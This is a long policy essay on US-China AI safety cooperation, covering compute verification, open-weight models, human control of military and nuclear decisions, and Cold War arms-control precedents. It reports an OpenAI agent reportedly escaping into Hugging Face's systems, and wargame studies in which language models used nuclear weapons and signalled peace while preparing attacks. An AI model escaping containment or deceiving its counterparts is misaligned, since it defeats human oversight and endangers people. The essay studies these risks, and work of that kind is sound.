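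Neither government has publicly offered to share its methods for testing dangerous abilities. American officials can download China's open-weight models and test them without asking, as they have done with Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM series, but Chinese officials can't do the same with the strongest American models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, and that Project Glasswing, the group of organisations that received it for defensive work, included no Chinese members. The refusal is understandable given what the model can do, but it leaves Beijing dependent on American accounts of the most capable system, which makes it harder for the two governments to agree on the danger.

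### Verification tools

Verification tools would let one country check a claim about AI in the other, such as how much computing power went into a training run. Bucknall and colleagues rank research on these tools among the safer subjects for cooperation, because checking a claim doesn't have to improve anyone's model. Using the tools is much harder than designing them, because a country would have to let its rival's equipment or inspectors near its data centres.

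Yonadav Shavit set out one design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, in a form that kept its contents private. The developer would keep a record of the whole run. An inspector could later pick a snapshot, repeat a small part of the training and check whether it produced the same result. If the results did not match, the developer would have to explain what the chips had been doing. Governments would also have to track advanced chips from the factory onward, because a developer could otherwise train on unregistered chips. Chip smuggling on its present scale would therefore be a problem for this scheme as well as for export controls.

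*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds other methods so that verification does not depend on just one. It describes six, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Separate devices may suit the United States and China better, because neither is likely to trust a security feature inside the other's chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think the combination could eventually work, but engineers have yet to build and test important parts of it.

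Inspections could reveal more than intended, since someone who enters a data centre to count chips also sees its security systems. A rival that helped to design an inspection tool might also hide a flaw that let it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors whose agreed resolution limited what observers could see.

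Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to develop such tools together. They could begin with a trial that leaves policy undecided. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The results helped bring a stalled test-ban treaty into force. In a similar trial for AI, each side might verify the size of one training run that the other had already made public.

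### Limits on training or release

Limits would do the most to reduce risk, because they could stop a dangerous model from being built or spread. The two governments might agree to bar companies from continuing a training run without an approved safety case, or from releasing the weights of a model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test. To check the first rule, each government would need to know about training that the other's companies now keep secret. The second would be easier to monitor, since anyone can test a model once its weights are public, but this would reveal a violation only after the model had spread.

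Neither side has offered to accept such limits. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In the Axios interview, Bessent said of executives who feared losing control of their models, "Well, then they should slow down." He was leaving the decision to the companies, but a company that slows down has no assurance that its competitors in either country will do the same.

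American experts disagree about whether limits should be a goal. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the governments could define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave red lines and release restrictions until after a long period of building trust. They are probably right about the order, since the two governments have not said who will answer the incident line and so are not ready to inspect each other's laboratories. But models are improving quickly, and under their approach neither side has a reason to accept a precaution that would make it lose the lead.

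### What shared practice could do for users elsewhere

A hospital in Manila or a bank in Dhaka can rarely test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour, so it depends on the developer's testing before release. If American and Chinese developers followed similar testing routines, users abroad would get a safer product whichever country's model they chose. If the two governments also published comparable results, a ministry could compare a Chinese model with an American one without relying on either side's advertising. Prompt notice of security flaws would also help. Other countries would not need to join the talks to benefit, but Washington and Beijing would have to publish what they learn.

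Closed models make such improvements easy to deliver, because when a developer repairs a safeguard on its own servers, every customer gets the repair at once. But customers also depend on the developer's government. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the company withdrew Fable from public use altogether, three days after releasing it. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, but according to MacCarthy and Schonander, it was still limiting the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users in mid-July.

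A developer cannot repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It may also never see how those copies are used, so the incident channel fails at its first step. If the attacker who broke into the South Korean banks ran a DeepSeek model on private machines, DeepSeek could not see the misuse, so Beijing had nothing to report. In the Axios interview, Bessent described the problem as models "80%, 90% as powerful, without guardrails that can be imported anywhere in the world".

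Safety work on open models therefore has to happen before release. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with text related to biological weapons, and the model resisted long attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. It could still use such information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The method would help less against hacking, which relies on the same programming skills that make a model useful. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved problem and a good subject for joint research.

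They also warn Washington against using safety talks to make China stop releasing open models, which Chinese companies use to spread their technology abroad. Beijing would see that as another attempt at containment, and the American government itself encourages open models. Users elsewhere might also object, since free models are often the only capable ones they can afford or adapt to their own languages. Cyber defenders use open models too. Xiao writes that one from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain an OpenAI agent that had reportedly escaped into Hugging Face's systems.

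A narrower rule could require extra tests, and perhaps a delay, only for open models that reach an agreed level of skill at hacking or biology. The delay would give software companies time to fix flaws the model could find. It would protect a hospital in Manila only if the hospital installed those fixes before the weights came out. It would do nothing about GLM-5.3 and other capable models that people have already downloaded.

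## Can they agree to keep humans in charge of weapons and nuclear launch?

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. Two years later, after the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This understanding would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but only the American side has described it.

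### The Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding

The American and Chinese accounts of the Lima meeting on 16 November 2024 contain the same two points on military AI. The presidents promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they said their countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. Neither account includes a way to check compliance.

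The Shenzhen understanding has no public text. Bessent described it on CNBC the day after the summit and called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. His wording shifted, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". Taken literally, the first version would require a person to be involved every time a drone selects a target. The last would allow software to run a war once a general had ordered it to begin. Reuters also referred to "other safeguards" in the agreement but named none.

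The Chinese account, which Xiong edited for publication, includes Xi's general call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention armed forces or record that Trump agreed. It also reports a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so Beijing had an obvious place to include a military promise if it thought it had made one.

The two accounts are compatible, since AI that always remains under human control would also be under human control in a fighter jet. But a rule this general gives Washington little basis for objecting later to a particular Chinese weapon. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may have turned a loose exchange between the presidents into something firmer than either intended.

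### What "major" and "involved" could mean

Both countries could probably accept Bessent's sentence without cancelling any weapons. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each target. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few armies would want to buy one. To qualify, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it has started and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

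It is unclear how large an operation must be to count as "major." One drone boat firing on another is surely minor, but a hundred boats doing so on the same afternoon could start a war, even if nobody decided to launch a major operation. Cyberattacks are even harder to classify. If a person tells an AI agent to explore a rival's military network, the agent may take thousands of steps on its own, and one of them could disable a radar.

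Defensive systems are a likely exception. Ships and air-defence batteries already have automatic modes, because an incoming missile may leave their crews only seconds to respond. The Pentagon's directive makes it easier to develop such weapons if a human supervises them. Yet defensive fire can kill the wrong people. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether that was correct.

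Humans were involved in that decision, so human involvement alone guarantees little. The problem is greater when a program produces recommendations faster than people can examine them. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target that a program called Lavender recommended in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts examined targets independently. If the report was right, the software made most of the decisions even though a person approved every strike.

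A useful agreement would have to specify which decisions require a person, what that person must see besides the program's recommendation, and how long they must have to refuse it. It would also need to limit how long an approval lasts, because what is at the target location may change in the days after an officer approves a strike.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command and control

A decision to use nuclear weapons depends on work that starts well before a president has to decide, and AI could be used at every stage.

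| Stage | What AI could do | What the Lima statement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sort satellite and radar signals and flag possible launches | Nothing |
| Assessment | Estimate what is coming, who sent it and where it will land | Nothing |
| Planning | Draw up possible replies and rank them | Nothing |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Human control |
| Communication | Route the order and look for tampering | Nothing specific |

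The early stages matter because they shape the president's choice. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president might have ten minutes or less to decide after officers detect and assess the attack. That is too little time to look at the raw data behind a program's conclusions.

A rule that humans must make the final decision does not cover the warnings they base it on, as the best-known false alarm shows. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. If the Soviet Union had replaced Petrov with a program that passed on every alarm above a certain confidence level,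 Soviet leaders would have received a warning of attack instead of a report of a malfunction. The arrangement would still have complied with the Lima statement, because the leaders would have made the final decision.

Better software might have recognised the sunlight, and this is the strongest argument for using AI in warning systems. It could compare more sensors than a tired officer can and find a fault sooner, which would give leaders more time. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test such a program largely on simulations. Attacks are also so rare that even an excellent program would mostly be wrong when it raised an alarm. If it examined 1,000 suspicious events a year and misread one in 10,000 as an attack, it would raise a false alarm about once a decade. At that rate, it would have raised about eight false alarms since 1945, with no real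 attack to detect.

The Pentagon's 2022 promise to keep a human "in the loop" goes further than the Lima statement because it applies to all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers at least some of the work of warning and assessment, though the promise still allows the use of AI in those stages. General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders decide faster but would never decide for them. China has published nothing as detailed. If Beijing adopted the words "informing and executing", the two countries would have a much broader joint promise than they have now, without negotiating new language.

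Even human control over nuclear launch would not prevent mistakes in a conventional war. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has warned about what he calls entanglement, in which the same satellites, radars and command posts serve both nuclear and conventional forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. An American program choosing targets for a conventional air campaign might recommend striking a launcher or a command post without recognising its nuclear role. Beijing could then see the strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

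### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play war games to see how AI would behave in such a crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, used a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Schneider wrote many of the scenarios for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. In the game, 214 national security experts played in teams as American advisers, and language models simulated the same kind of teams. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions.

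Humans and models agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Their aggression and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion between the players or simply to state what the team would do. The written discussions contained little real interaction, and the models could not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and preferences. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the exact differences are out of date, but the study is still valuable because few others compare models with human experts.

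*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers to show which was more extreme.

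Payne's game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an officer acting without orders. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. The US-China incident channel is meant to solve much the same problem.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Attacks on the scale of a full nuclear war were rare but did occur. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They also signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack.

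Deadlines changed the results greatly. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, and Payne found it rather passive in them. When the scenario set a time limit, it won six of eight games and would use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with deadlines, winning every open-ended game but only a third of those with a time limit. There were few games, but a tester who had tried only open-ended crises would have judged GPT-5.2 cautious. A military that certified an AI adviser after a few exercises could misjudge it in the same way.

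Such games are poor evidence of what a government would do. The models were playing to win, and nobody would die if they lost. Their choices may reflect the strategic writing and fiction in their training data as much as any settled tendency. Payne thinks simulations are useful for analysing strategy only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning, and no humans played his game. No government is known to have given a language model authority over nuclear weapons, and a military would probably adapt a model before using it for planning.

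In both experiments, the models took the place of the humans, so neither tested the arrangement that the Lima statement permits, in which a human leader takes advice from an AI system. Payne's results are a good reason not to give a model the final decision, which neither government says it wants to do. They are weaker evidence about the risk of AI advice, since a sensible president might reject an aggressive recommendation. Researchers could study that risk by giving real officers AI advice under time pressure, making some of it wrong, and counting how often the officers notice.

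### Why neither side can easily check

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals seldom limit their weapons even when both would save money. Each side has to see enough of the other's forces to know that it is not cheating, but an inspection that reveals this much may also reveal enough to help an attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies the inspector without endangering the inspected country, and often no such level exists.

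In Iraq, for example, UN inspectors needed wide access after the 1991 Gulf War to establish whether Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons. The United States, which wanted him out of power, could use the same access to locate his security forces. American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on them, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had little left to hide.

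Inspections of nuclear missiles have sometimes balanced verification with secrecy. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads while covers hid their design. The count could expose cheating, but it gave little help to anyone planning an attack on the missile, because satellites had already found its silo.

Nuclear command software is much harder to inspect safely. To prove that no computer can launch Chinese missiles on its own, Beijing would have to show Americans every path by which an order can reach the crews, including the code, the communication links, the checks that prove an order is genuine, and the procedures for when the leaders are dead. If Beijing showed them only an officer at a console with a button, they would not learn what happens when nobody presses it. But the full information would also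 help an attacker cut China's leaders off from their missiles. The United States would have the same objection to Chinese inspectors.

Software can also change after the inspectors leave. The difference between a program that recommends a launch and one that orders it could be a single setting, which an engineer might change in minutes, so an inspector's findings may be out of date within hours. Findings about missile silos stay true for longer because a silo takes months to build, often in view of satellites.

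Cryptography could let inspectors detect changes to a computer's software without reading it. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it at the next visit. This would not show whether the original software was safe, or whether another computer somewhere else could also send orders. Military software also needs frequent security repairs, and each repair would change the fingerprint and require a new explanation. Even a perfect check of the software would not detect a standing order telling officers to approve whatever the computer recommends.

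AI is also harder to limit by agreement than missiles are. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when a technology is widespread in both civilian and military use and inspectors cannot easily tell the two apart. A model that summarises satellite pictures for farmers may differ little from one that does so for a missile force. The two governments might one day count chips and data centres to limit training, but inspectors would learn almost nothing from those counts about whether a model had a civilian or military use.

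The best reply to these objections is that a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch needs less checking than most. Leaders who have spent their careers acquiring power do not usually want to hand their most important decision to a machine, and Xi in particular leads a party that insists on controlling the armed forces. If neither side gains by cheating, neither needs to inspect the other closely.

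That is mostly true in peacetime, but automation appeals to a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guard against this. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. According to most accounts, a human would still make the final launch decision, so Perimeter might satisfy a loose rule on human control, even though the transfer of authority would depend on sensors. China has more reason than the United States to worry about a surprise attack, because its arsenal is smaller.

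Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited by Payne, suggests that automation may also make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A rival cannot hope that fear will stop an automated launch. But this only works if the rival knows about the system, so a government that automated its threats for this reason would want to announce it. The cheating that is hardest to detect, such as a secret backup system, would therefore deter rivals the least.

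Verification therefore matters less for the launch decision than for warning, planning and conventional weapons, where both militaries have strong reasons to automate. For those uses, the two governments could at least publish their policies and describe how they test systems and train operators. This would not prove that either government was following its policies, but officers and legislators in each country could hold their own government to what it had published.

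### Military AI summits and UN votes

Both powers have been less willing to make commitments on military AI when other countries write the text. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. There, about 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States joined about 60 states in endorsing a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not.

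Neither the United States nor China endorsed the final document at the third summit on military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending did, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. Its 20 non-binding principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. The document asked governments to share information about their oversight only where national security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma over how far to restrict themselves.

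Washington had earlier tried to lead on the subject with its own political declaration. The first version, presented at The Hague in 2023, included the promise to keep humans in control of actions "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The final version, which more than 50 states have endorsed, leaves it out. China has not endorsed the declaration.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
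| The Hague summit, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | In favour | In favour |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Did not support |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

In December 2024, the United States and China both voted for a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI at the UN, which passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. The resolution was mainly a request for governments' views. On a separate resolution about autonomous weapons, the United States voted in favour in 2024 and against in 2025, while China abstained both times.

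The clearest test came in 2025, when Mexico and other states proposed a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, asking nuclear-armed states to keep those systems under human control and oversight. More than 110 states voted for it and fewer than ten against, but the United States and Russia were among the opponents, and China did not support it. Washington had promised much the same thing in 2022, so it probably objected to states without nuclear weapons defining what human control requires, rather than to human control itself. The American and Chinese governments can interpret the Lima statement between themselves, or ignore it, but other countries can cite a UN resolution when they press the two governments to keep humans in control.

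### Russia joins the talks

On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin in the first talks between the three countries' leaders, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). In the joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and did not mention AI. The American government had not released the document when AP reported on it.

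Putin told a press conference after the trilateral meeting in Shenzhen that the three had discussed the opportunities and threats AI creates, according to Парламентская газета's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper. He gave no details, and nothing suggests that they agreed on anything about AI.

The South China Morning Post reported before the summit that the leaders might agree to control the use of AI in nuclear command, and that Beijing had proposed discussing nuclear transparency instead of holding full arms talks. Lenta.ru's *Целесообразность темы ИИ для встречи Трампа, Путина и Си Цзиньпина оценили* (2026) relayed the report and asked Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian arms control researcher, about it. He did not believe the report, since China had shown no interest in nuclear transparency before.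 He thought working-level discussions at the UN were enough for now. He said that nobody was ready for serious transparency on AI and nuclear weapons, and that well-meaning slogans raised more questions than they settled.

Stefanovich was right about the outcome, but he also acknowledged that limits on the number of warheads would interest Beijing even less. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have over 5,000, so a treaty freezing current numbers would leave China far behind. A rule against automated launch would not require China to give up any warheads. This makes AI one of the easier subjects for the promised nuclear dialogue, if that dialogue starts. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reported that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American group, doubted that one meeting would achieve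 much and asked for more than "diplomatic theater".

Including Russia could make such a rule more valuable, because Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, but it could also make the rule harder to agree on. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. Biden and Xi did not have to decide in Lima whether a launch is under human control if the officers get their authority from a computer, as they would under Perimeter, but a three-way agreement would have to settle this.

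## How can an agreement between two powers change the risks of countries outside it?

An agreement between two rivals can change the risks to a country outside it in at least five ways. It can make the country safer by reducing accidental clashes near its territory, by limiting the weapons or AI models the two supply to it and its neighbours, or by setting a good rule for the two that other governments copy. The two may also jointly press other countries to accept limits, which can help or harm those countries. Finally, one of the two may give up its interest in the country in return for something it wants more. If that power was the country's protector, the country is in more danger than before.

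No agreement on AI has run long enough to show how it affects countries outside it. Most of the evidence comes from the Cold War, especially détente, the calmer period in US-Soviet relations during the 1970s. In Moscow in May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a statement on how their countries would behave. *Basic Principles of Relations* (The American Presidency Project, 1972) includes the assurance that better relations were "not directed against third countries and their interests". A Soviet speech in the files of the Ford Library likewise denied that the two would "impose their will upon other nations", as people evidently suspected they might.

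### Fewer clashes near other countries

A collision or misread manoeuvre between rival forces operating close together can start a fight that neither government wanted, often near another country's coast. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making low passes over an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Two weeks earlier, Soviet warships had collided with an American destroyer in the Sea of Japan. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes these incidents as the climax of nearly a decade of dangerous encounters. Norway and Japan were American allies, so a naval battle off either coast could have drawn them in.

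In 1968 the United States proposed talks on preventing incidents at sea, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 25 May 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, hold surveillance ships at a safe distance, use agreed signals and stop mock attacks. It did not limit how many ships either navy had or where it sent them. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints.

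Pedrozo reports that the number of incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years. In October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them. Relations were already improving in those years, so these results can't be attributed to the agreement alone.

The events of 1980 are better evidence, because relations were very bad. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, and in April the US Navy complained of repeated Soviet violations around one of its ships in the Barents Sea. Navy leaders considered postponing the annual review, but a Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and the delegation flew to Moscow two weeks later (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans declined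 only the more lavish entertainment. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when his side complained about a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped", and that American pilots had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

The agreement reduced the danger but did not end it. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book, cites his count of more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. The rules covered only the two countries' forces. A Norwegian trawler benefited from safer seas but had no right under them to complain if a Soviet destroyer came too close.

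The most likely weakness of a similar arrangement with China is that it would cover too few of the organisations involved. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who opposes such an arrangement, points out that civilian agencies carried out most Chinese harassment of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009, and a deal between navies would not cover them. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships stopped in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and forced it to halt. An AI agreement between defence ministries would also fail to cover a dangerous system that belonged to a company or a coast guard.

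### Limits on what the two powers supply

Most smaller states buy their advanced weapons abroad. If their suppliers limit sales, these states have fewer weapons to use in a local conflict, and a war may be shorter. The suppliers have to act together, because a buyer refused by one can go to the other. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) makes this argument about nuclear technology. Without a cartel to regulate sales, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder, which makes it easier for a buyer to get what it needs.

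Détente began without any such limit on conventional weapons. On his way home from the Moscow summit, Nixon stopped in Tehran and promised the Shah of Iran almost any non-nuclear weapon he wanted. Iran bought more than $10 billion worth of American arms over the next five years.

President Jimmy Carter tried to limit sales of conventional arms through talks with the Soviet Union, which opened in 1977 and went through four rounds in a year. The last round, in Mexico City, ended on 15 December 1978 with only an agreement to meet again, according to NZPA's *Arms-limit talks sag*. The two sides had disagreed about which regions to discuss. The Americans wanted to begin with Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The Soviets wanted to add regions that included Iran, South Korea and China, but the White House refused. On the day the round ended, Carter announced that the United States would open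 full diplomatic relations with Beijing.

Each side blamed the other for the breakdown of the talks. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained that the Americans had offered only regions that interested them and then walked out, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Carter replied that the talks should begin with regions where neither country had long-standing commitments, not with places like South Korea or Vietnam. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown had advised against accepting regions the Soviets proposed merely to get Moscow to discuss Africa. The two leaders agreed to resume the talks but never did. In the mid-1980s, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Limiting Arms Sales to Third World* was still urging the two countries to resume them.

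Carter's approach was sensible diplomacy, but it would have limited weapons supplies first in the places where limits were least needed. Suppliers are most reluctant to restrain themselves where they have the most at stake, and those are also the places where their weapons do the most damage.

Limits on nuclear exports worked better. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. According to Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, the two powers had almost all the world's trade in nuclear fuel until 1977, and they demanded strict inspections even from buyers that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There were few sellers, and neither power wanted its customers to have nuclear weapons.

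A supply limit can also harm the side that has fewer weapons when the limit begins. The UN arms embargo on Yugoslavia in 1991 left the Bosnian government badly outgunned, because Serb forces had inherited most of the Yugoslav army's heavy weapons. A limit on AI models with strong hacking skills could have a similar effect. Banks and hospitals that wanted to use such models to find their own security flaws would lose access, while attackers kept the copies they had already downloaded.

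### Rules that others copy

Two powers can save other governments a lot of work by writing a rule, testing it and showing that it is safe to follow. After signing an incidents-at-sea agreement with the United States, the Soviet Union signed similar agreements with Britain in 1986 and with several other NATO members by the end of the decade. These countries' navies also operated near Soviet ships, so the new agreements gave them direct protection that the US-Soviet agreement had not.

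Agreements modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement do not always keep the parts that made it work. The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998 that borrowed many of its provisions, including the annual meetings. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the 1998 agreement left out the special signals that American and Soviet crews used to tell each other what they were about to do. The American delegation also avoided the name "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War. In 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code that contains signals for unplanned encounters.

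Pedrozo sees a deeper difference. The Americans and Soviets both wanted to sail freely on the world's oceans, and disagreed mainly about how their ships should behave around each other. But the United States and China disagree about whether foreign military ships may gather intelligence within 200 nautical miles of China's coast, and a rule about keeping a safe distance can't settle that.

Countries that still want to do what an agreement bans will refuse to follow it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in August 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and more than 100 other states joined them. This spared people everywhere a great deal of radioactive fallout. But France and China were still developing their arsenals and did not join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

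The two powers show little interest in borrowing AI rules from anyone else. The economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) points out in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that Europe's AI Act already provides for model evaluations, incident reports and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. She fears that Washington and Beijing will manage their own incidents bilaterally while each leads a separate group of countries, and that Brussels will be left regulating products it doesn't make. Other governments would then choose between two sets of rules based on whose technology they bought.

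Weak rules spread as easily as strong ones, perhaps more easily. If the two powers put Bessent's vague phrase about keeping a human "involved" into an agreement, other armies could adopt it without changing any of their weapons. They could then cite it to anyone who asked them for a stronger rule.

### Joint pressure on everybody else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and asks all others to renounce them. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, gives the cutoff for joining the official nuclear powers as New Year's Day 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union, then on opposite sides of the war in Vietnam, did the most to write the treaty.

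Before Washington and Moscow could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they had to settle West Germany's nuclear role. Washington had been planning a NATO nuclear force with West German participation, and Moscow feared any step that might bring the Germans closer to their own bomb. Between 1964 and 1966 the two powers agreed on a formula that left NATO's existing arrangements alone and denied West Germany independent nuclear weapons. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, calls this the critical and often overlooked deal that opened the way to the treaty. Some German politicians were furious. Franz Josef Strauss, a former defence minister, compared the treaty to the one imposed on Germany at Versailles. But West Germany kept its American protection, and a German bomb would have frightened its neighbours as well as Moscow.

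*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) offers an explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Coe restated it in a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019). If one power let an ally build the bomb, the other would have a reason to let one of its own allies do the same, so neither would gain much on the other. Both would also lose influence, because an ally with its own bomb can ignore its protector. They had already learned this from France, which tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and from China, which tested one in 1964 after quarrelling with Moscow. Both powers were therefore better off stopping all countries, including their own allies.

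Policing every country takes a lot of resources, so the scheme also needs willing members. Most countries would rather live in a region where nobody has nuclear weapons than in one where everybody does, and they will give up the option of having them if they trust their neighbours to do the same. The two powers then have to coerce only a few. Coe and Vaynman argue that the powers can sustain enforcement only if most states comply willingly, and that those states comply only if somebody stops the rest.

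Verdier's model shows who needs persuading. Let z be what a country would gain over its local rival by having the bomb alone, and c the cost of building it. The nuclear powers offer a reward, a, for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty, d, for staying out. The country joins if

a + d ≥ z − c.

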